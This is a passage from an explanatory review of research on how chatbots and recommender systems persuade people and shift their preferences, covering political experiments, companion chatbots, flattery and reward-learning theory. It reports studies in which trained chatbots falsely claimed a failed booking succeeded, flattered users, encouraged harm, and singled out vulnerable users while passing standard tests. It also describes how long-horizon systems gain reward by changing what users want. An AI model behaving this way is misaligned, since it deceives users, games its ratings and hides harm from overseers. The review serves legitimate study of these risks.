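In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 266 people on 50 controversial topics, in which some participants debated a chatbot set up to oppose them. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved much more, towards theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. The study is small, and its result contrasts with the large effects in the bigger experiments, where researchers told the models to be as persuasive as they could. The result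 suggests that the effect of a mild instruction to take the other side can weaken over a conversation.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of hidden persuasion in everyday use. In a preregistered field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot he had built to argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

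Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a two-answer version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the stealth chatbot would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above 51% of it, and the open conversation would move them to above 64%.

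The stealth effect may not be real. If the three groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anything from slightly negative to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range. With or without that adjustment, the data make it unlikely that eight weeks of quiet nudging has as much effect as one frank argument.

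Timing accounts for some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, whereas the effect of a stealthy remark in the second week had six weeks to fade. In the British experiments with 707 issues, roughly two fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation had faded that much, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the stealth effect.

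### Receiving and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person first has to receive a message, and only then can she accept or reject it. If R is the message's reach and A is the average change among those who receive it, the average change across everyone is

change = R × A

A tiny result can therefore come from a failure at either step. Suppose a stealthy argument is as persuasive as an open one once a user receives it, so A is 0.36. Kalla's result of 0.034 would then mean that only about 9% of users received the argument. That is possible, since most people rarely bring up economic policy when asking for help with an unrelated task. Alternatively, the subject may have come up for everyone, but the chatbot's case was about a tenth as strong because an argument that has to stay hidden can't include 37 factual claims. Users may also have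 skimmed past the argument to get to the part of the answer they wanted. These explanations can all be partly true, and the average alone isn't enough to separate them.

If the problem is that occasions are rare, the effect would be larger on a subject people ask about every day, such as health or work. If stealth itself weakens the argument, more occasions would help less, and a more capable system might do better by finding subtler arguments that still work. The experiment also concerned only one policy, on which participants already had a view. It doesn't show what happens over several years, on questions a person has never considered, or when a chatbot tilts its answers on hundreds of subjects in the same direction.

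Zaller's steps also help to reconcile Kalla's result with the writing experiments, in which people's views shifted although they hadn't agreed to be persuaded. Williams-Ceci and colleagues assigned the topic, so the task ensured that every participant received the message, spending several minutes writing about the issue with slanted suggestions in front of them. Kalla let users choose the topic. Participants hadn't consented to persuasion in either study, so lack of consent can't explain why the writing experiments found a sizeable effect and Kalla found hardly any. The difference in attention could explain it, as could the difference in timing, since the writers answered the survey straight after the task. A field test in which people used a biased writing assistant for their ordinary writing over two months would help to separate these explanations.

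### The price of a changed mind

Campaigns pay for attention, so the cost of this first step can be roughly estimated. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Both immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points, and it was still about 5 points higher a month later. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI.

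The researchers then tried to get people outside a survey to talk to the chatbot. They bought some advertisements on Meta's platforms that simply invited people to chat and others that offered a dollar for doing so. They also worked out the cost of hiring people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing people a YouTube advertisement they can't skip.

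| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The last column is the cost of one conversation or view divided by the share of people it persuades. For example, if a conversation costs $2.39 and has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, a campaign pays for 20 conversations, or about $48, to persuade one person.

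Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the published version of these estimates when he says that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But the comparison with advertising relies on choices that favor the chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where people aren't told to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers also used the advertising price that campaign professionals reported for the 2024 election, which was at least six times what Google's own data suggested.

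Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came through Meta. A "persuaded voter" in this study is someone who changed her answer about college fees, and she may still vote as she did before.

Chatbots have improved since then. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, they had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign-style video on the same question about college fees. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per person persuaded would fall by a third. But a more persuasive chatbot doesn't get more people to talk to it. The Meta advertisement that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one for every hundred people. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement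 to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. Simon also considers getting people's attention a harder problem than being persuasive.

### Three million text messages

American campaigns sought voters' attention by text message in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and an AI agent texts each voter and answers anyone who replies. The campaign can read the conversations, and one vendor's system scores each person from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign.

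Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that his firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 messages. For Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, 23,000 texts led to conversations with about 400 people, a slightly higher rate.

Chen and colleagues measured an effect on views on college fees of 13 points on the day and 5 points a month later. If each conversation had that effect, Vector's 35,000 conversations would change about 4,550 minds at first, and about 1,750 would still be changed a month later. That is one lasting change for every 1,700 messages. Parsi's 400 conversations would win him 20 people after a month.

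This calculation leaves out a good deal. A campaign may text the same voter many times, so Vector may have reached far fewer people than the number of messages suggests. If each voter got five messages, Vector reached 600,000 people and nearly 6% of them talked to the agent. The total might also include the agent's own replies during conversations, which would make the first approach more successful than it appears. Many of the people who reply may already be supporters, with nothing to change. The effect comes from paid participants discussing a policy, and a conversation about a well-known candidate would probably have less effect. On the other hand, Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, much longer than anyone talked in the experiments.

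The sum also leaves out voters whom the texts annoyed, supporters whom a conversation persuaded to turn out, and what the campaign learned. Parsi telephoned voters whom the system had marked as strongly opposed to him, so his chatbot served partly to find people for a human to call.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a campaign, which has to recruit its audience, but less so for a company that slants a chatbot people already use. If 1.2% of people agree to a conversation that moves them by 21 points, the average movement across everyone is a quarter of a point. Kalla's stealth effect averaged 1 point across the people who had the chatbot, four times as much. To match it, an open conversation would have to reach about 5% of them.

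In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman worries about this kind of scale and calls the influence of writing assistants "the subtlest of manipulations". The 1-point figure may be noise, and a company that tilted its answers for millions of people would risk someone noticing. Still, a weak influence that reaches everyone can have a larger total effect than a strong one that most people ignore.

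### AI advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns also used AI to make ordinary advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated ads by the last weekend before the vote on 3 November. More than $187 million had been spent promoting them, compared with about $50,000 for such ads in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the 300. One showed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both men won, in an election that went heavily to the Democrats, as many polls had predicted.

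Researchers and campaign strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to believe or had altered real images, and that voters may have found them manipulative. Foreign operations had trouble being seen. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked networks on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach an audience, though they can reach one if an influencer or politician shares their material.

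Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes the lack of visible effects as a sign that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool for changing minds, somebody should have seen it work. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already swing national elections at will, but weaker evidence against modest effects. Talarico might have won by more without the Bible advertisement, and 1,750 changed minds wouldn't be visible in a national result. The AI ads are also a poor test of conversational persuasion, because they used AI to make pictures and video for people to watch. A campaign could fairly easily measure the effect of the texts by not sending them to a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups a month later.

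## Companions, advisers and flattery over weeks of use

Using a slanted chatbot for eight weeks barely changed the political views of Kalla's participants. But many people now return to the same chatbot for company or for advice about a job or a boyfriend, and it might come to influence them in ways that a stranger in a survey can't.

A woman who has had good advice from a chatbot about her boiler and her tax return may stop checking what it tells her about her brother. Asking it may become a habit, and if she enjoys the conversations, she may miss them when they stop. Advice can also change her preferences indirectly. If she leaves her job because the chatbot suggested it, she will have new colleagues and routines, and a year later she may want different things as a result. If the chatbot keeps telling her she is right, it could harden a preference she already had. Researchers call it sycophancy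 when a chatbot agrees with users or praises them more than is warranted.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen argued that influence builds up over time. If so, experiments limited to one conversation understate it. Later studies that followed people over days or weeks only partly support this claim.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

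Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot behaved like someone looking for a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that goes with relationship-seeking talk. They then added some amount of it while the model was running:

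h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal representation, v is the direction (called a steering vector), and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was warm, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it was the ordinary model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

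On the first day, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation this gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. People who had a relationship-seeking version also became more attached to it. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. By the end they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

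Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a possible sign of dependency. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if everyone's ratings drifted up or down at random, so that share isn't alarming by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. It found one additional person with the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal matters.

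It's less clear how much of this came from repetition. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI company a month later. But any effect of that conversation had a month to fade, while the daily users answered at the end of their month of use. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been the mild sadness many people feel when anything pleasant ends.

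Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked when the chatbot's relationship-seeking was set to a dose of about 0.5, and people reacted against the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28. A company could therefore probably make people want its chatbot more by making it somewhat friendlier, but the gains would soon stop.

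Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants could easily tell whether their chatbot had it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them. However, the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes over the five days could have had other causes, such as the different topic each day.

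Weeks of conversation give a chatbot far more information about someone than the short profiles in the political experiments did, so these results are some evidence against the idea that a chatbot gains great influence just by having more information about a person. But the researchers weren't trying to move anyone towards a particular view. If they had been, the system might have used that information very differently.

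### How often people do what a chatbot suggests

Even one conversation can affect what people do weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 62% even of those who had rated their problem as very serious.

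In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed behaviour, because the two groups got advice about different things. A man with a bad back who is told to stretch more has probably heard it before, and he might have started stretching that month anyway. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to assign people with the same problem to different recommendations and check what they did.

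Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who got personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who got unpersonalized advice. Overall, though, discussing a problem briefly lowered well-being and, after a few weeks, left people no better off than talking about hobbies.

Someone who follows advice about how to get a promotion already wanted the promotion. The adviser could still have considerable power, since choosing the advice gives some control over what that person does. But Luettgau and colleagues had the chatbot give advice meant to help, and filtered out anything harmful. People may be less willing to follow advice that serves somebody else. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers grew warier of an AI that misled them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which people seldom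 adopted moral advice that was poorly justified.

### Being told you're right

An adviser can influence people even by only agreeing with them, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

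In the most realistic of three experiments that followed, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed felt more in the right afterwards, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote messages to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

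These gaps come from comparing flattery with criticism, so they don't show the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person less often. A man who hears nothing about why his sister was upset may see no reason to apologize, even if he cares about her as much as he did before.

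Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal decisions, often ones where the chatbot could do harm by agreeing, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

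People usually preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (about 0.19 standard deviations) among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The flattered group was also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people.

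Ibrahim and colleagues found that the change in where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and lasted, with little sign that it grew with each week of flattery. But people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they didn't rate its advice as more useful.

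A chatbot that flatters everyone is no better at steering people than one that favours each user's party. Selective flattery could work better, though none of these experiments tested it. A system could praise a user whenever she leaned towards what its owner wanted and respond coolly when she didn't, without making an argument she could object to.

### Wanting the chatbot and wanting other things

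Kirk says in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that AI systems "actively shape and influence our preferences over time". Her own experiment supports this for one kind of preference, how much people want AI company. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar change in whom people want to ask for advice, and Cheng and colleagues found one in people's willingness to use the same chatbot again. These preferences matter commercially, and they could give a chatbot more opportunities to influence someone on other subjects.

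There is much less evidence that weeks of use change wider values, such as how much someone cares about honesty, family or money, and researchers have seldom measured them. The closest measure in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one might be wrong, and three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on it. Lower satisfaction with friends could be an early sign that people value their friends less, but it could equally mean that they had begun to expect more of them.

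Kirk and colleagues did find a change in how people saw AI systems in general, not just the chatbot they had used. After a month of use, people with relationship-seeking versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The belief is about facts, but it could affect preferences, because someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer may want laws to protect it.

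### Signs of lost control in real conversations

Experimenters can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that encourages their delusions, so evidence about the worst cases has to come from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person ends up with false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her values. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters comes to accept, under pressure she doesn't notice, that the economy should come first.

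AI models analyzed the conversations, and no person read them. A small model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user. If it rated the potential moderate or higher, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

| Type of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs it happened |
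|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI for moral judgement generally | 0.01% to 0.08% | None detected |
| Actions | The user lets the AI decide many things across her life | 0.01% to 0.08% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figures aren't a share of those in the column before. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this potential than to others.

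These rates could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues think they probably missed cases, because someone who regrets following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot. But when harms are this rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the rate. If the model wrongly flagged signs of a distorted action in one conversation in 5,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.02%. The researchers also compared the model's severity ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that meets this standard could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

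Even perfect ratings couldn't show that Claude changed anyone. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years and opened the chatbot looking for agreement. The agreement might strengthen his belief or make no difference, and nobody can observe what he would have believed without it. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not users' lives before or after them. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed.

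The lack of any detected change in value judgements is weak evidence that none happened, because people who come to hold a new value rarely describe it as a distortion, and a transcript seldom shows what they valued before. Users' regrets are easier to interpret. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said "it wasn't me". They had acted on the AI's words, but they could still judge those words by their own values and reject them.

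Following the same people over time only partly shows whether companion chatbots lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But people who have already lost touch with friends may turn to a chatbot as a result. The researchers statistically corrected for the nearly two thirds of users who didn't answer the second survey, but that correction can't establish whether the chatbot use or the isolation came first. In Kirk and colleagues' randomized experiment, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

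The trials of companionship, advice and flattery all recruited adults. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of American teenagers said they use chatbots for personal support, but the survey didn't measure how this affected them. The effects could be larger for teenagers than for adults, because teenagers have less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with. Testing this would require a study that follows adolescents over time.

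## Why a system trained on human responses can gain by changing what people want

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose what the AI would do. But a system can also end up changing people without being asked to, because doing so raises the score its developers train it to increase.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a video service shows someone a clip and records her response as a number, such as minutes watched. Engineers use many such numbers to adjust the software so that it more often makes the kinds of choices that scored well. This is ordinary learning from feedback, but seeing the clip may also have made her slightly keener on clips of that sort. If so, the service makes its next choice for someone whose preferences it has already helped to change.

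*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls this effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. Software that can change its users as well as learn about them has a second way to improve its score. The paper calls an incentive hidden when the software behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and warns that a change in the training method could lead the software to act on it.

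How much a system can gain by changing what people want depends on its horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward, the score the system earns for its actions. A myopic system has a horizon of one step, so it does whatever earns the most reward right now. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward, can use a longer horizon, and then a loss now may be worth taking for a larger gain later.

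### Documentaries and clips

In a hypothetical example, documentaries produce 0.6 units of engagement from a viewer in every session. Provocative clips produce 0.5 the first time, and each viewing raises engagement with the next clip by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9.

A myopic system shows a documentary because 0.6 is more than 0.5. It faces the same choice in every session, so it never shows a clip, and its engagement over ten sessions totals 6.0. Showing a clip every time would produce 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the first four sessions and 0.9 in each of the other six, for a total of 8.0. The running total for clips is lower for the first two sessions, equal after the third and higher from the fourth onward. A system that maximizes engagement over all ten sessions will therefore show clips.

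The system only has to learn that showing clips now goes with more engagement later, which doesn't require any concept of taste. The result depends on the viewer's appetite for clips growing as she watches. If each clip bored her a little more, documentaries would produce more engagement over any horizon. Engagement also doesn't distinguish liking from wanting, so at 0.9 she may enjoy the clips more or only find it harder to stop watching them.

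### When the reward function itself changes

The usual mathematical model of such a system, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. That leaves no room for a viewer whose tastes change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's state of mind, θ, to the model. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ:

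T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to s′ and θ′ after action a

The state of mind, θ, covers everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. So θ may change because her beliefs change, even if her preferences, in the sense used here, stay the same.

If the system collects each reaction as it happens, it maximizes the expected value of

R_θ0(s0, a0, s1) + R_θ1(s1, a1, s2) + R_θ2(s2, a2, s3) + …

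where the number after θ marks the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximizing it. Their example is Bob, who starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories. The first one costs 100 units by Bob's own standards but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. The influence starts to pay at the third step, so with any longer horizon the best policy is to convert Bob.

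They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way, certain change from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the change over a long enough horizon. The gain repeats at every step, so it eventually outweighs any initial loss. The documentary case has five levels of taste, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the reasoning is the same.

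The proof shows what an ideal optimizer would do if such a change were available. It leaves open whether a real system could find one and whether real people can be influenced so reliably.

Shortening the horizon can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets more clicks now but reduces trust later, so a myopic system shows it while a more far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A myopic system would keep the viewer on documentaries, but only because clips start out less engaging.

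### Which preferences should judge the change?

Whether the clips are good for the viewer depends on when someone asks her.

| Preferences used to judge | Ten documentaries | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Those she has in each session | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Those she has at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The last row is based on her preferences after clips have changed them. If the service had shown only documentaries, she would still value a clip at 0.5, and would judge at the end that documentaries had been the better choice. She would end up approving of whichever the service picked, so asking her afterwards can't show which was better.

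Training a system on a user's initial preferences removes the reward for making the user easier to please, but it can also hold the user to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user named Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. A system trained on initial preferences may also still influence the user. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

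A system judged by people's final preferences, meaning the ones they hold after it has influenced them, can gain by changing people so that they are pleased with it. Common methods for training chatbots resemble this, according to Carroll and colleagues, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or authoritative tone may already have influenced them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their own most careful proposal allows an action only if the result is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If the viewer would otherwise have watched documentaries, this standard rules out the clips because they are worse by her initial preferences. But it may allow nothing at all when the preferences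 a person could come to have conflict enough. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

We can't tell from the totals alone whether the long-horizon system is manipulating people. If the documentaries were familiar pop songs and the clips were opera, which takes a few hearings to enjoy, the totals would be the same, but the system would look more like a good music teacher than a manipulator.

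One response is to ask what people think about the change itself, which brings in the meta-preferences defined earlier. The viewer might be glad to develop a taste for opera but dismayed to develop one for provocative clips. If she counts becoming a clip enthusiast as a loss of more than 2 units, documentaries are the better choice even over ten sessions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. This would help, but influence can also change meta-preferences, and after ten clips she may no longer mind the change. Many people have also never considered what they'd like their taste in videos to be.

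Another response, which Nora Ammann gives in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, is to judge the process instead of the outcome. She calls a change in someone's values illegitimate when the person can't determine it for herself or correct its course, or is significantly impeded from doing so. Someone who goes to the opera because a friend loves it, and can leave whenever she likes, passes this test. Someone whose feed has quietly filled up with clips does worse, because she may not notice the change and so has no chance to stop it.

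This explains why the two stories feel different even though the arithmetic is the same. But people welcome some changes that can't be reversed partway through, such as becoming a parent, so the power to correct course can't be the only test. Many cases also fall between a friend's invitation and a hidden campaign. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a longer list of requirements: a person's values should develop coherently, with her reflective endorsement, on a sound factual basis and within limits against manipulation. It also points out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, often with wide approval. These criteria are sensible, but an engineer would still have to find a way for software to measure "reflective endorsement".

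### Limiting how far the system moves people

A simpler rule limits the size of the change, whatever its direction. Suppose the service may raise the viewer's taste for clips by at most 0.3. It can show three clips, which earn 1.8, and must then return to documentaries, which earn 4.2 over the other seven sessions. The total is 6.0, the same as for documentaries alone, so the system gains nothing by showing the clips. The limit would also block changes the viewer might welcome, such as learning to love opera.

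To apply a limit, a company has to know before release how much a recommender will change people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it can infer their current preferences and predict their next choice. A new recommender then picks items for simulated users, the model predicts what they choose, and the researchers add those choices to the record and repeat the process. This shows how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

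The researchers then compare those preferences with two "safe" baselines: the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. The penalized recommender earns reward for choices that score well by users' current preferences and by both baselines.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
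|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences furthest from where they began. The penalty corrected most of this shift, as expected, since the researchers scored the recommender on the same measures they had trained it to raise. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the myopic system. A drop that large would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

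When the researchers used only what their model could infer from users' choices, as a real company would have to, they still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But they overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total score across the three measures, putting it at 8.9 when it was actually 6.3. An audit that relied on such estimates could approve a system it should have rejected.

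The random baseline also has a weakness, as the documentary case shows. A random feed removes the influence of the recommender's aims but still reflects what is in the catalogue. If it showed clips half the time, the viewer would still develop a taste for them, just more slowly. Ten clips are worth about 7.1 by the tastes she would have developed on that feed. They also earn 8.0 in real time and are worth 5.0 by her initial preferences, for a total of 20.1. Documentaries total 18.0 on the same three measures, so the penalized system would still choose clips.

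### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained to get good ratings from its users. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

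Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a hidden booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the trip, or to talk the user out of going. It agreed with political views, however extreme, and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When users were only considering something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users much more likely to do it.

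In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to pick out those users and give them that encouragement, while giving the others proper advice. A test of average behaviour alone could easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before. Mixing in safety training, or having another AI filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

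The targeting was probably easier than it would be with real people, because the chatbot could read the researchers' descriptions of the vulnerable users, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Most of the results also concern winning approval more than changing preferences, since the simulated therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing. The clearest case of influencing someone is the undecided smoker, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic because they arranged for users to enjoy the harmful act and then give better ratings.

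The thumbs-up pattern that Sharma and colleagues later found in real conversations supports part of the premise, because it means training on users' ratings could reward harmful answers in practice. The pattern doesn't show that such training produced those answers, or that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out its most vulnerable users.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The loop can also run through a whole population, if a chatbot learns from millions of people and then talks to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could entrench a society's existing beliefs, even false ones. In its model, each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and also hears from an AI that combines everyone's opinions. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes her own opinion, so she counts the same evidence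 twice. The AI then picks up her increased confidence and passes it back to everyone.

With N agents, one of them the AI, the group is certain to miss the truth when

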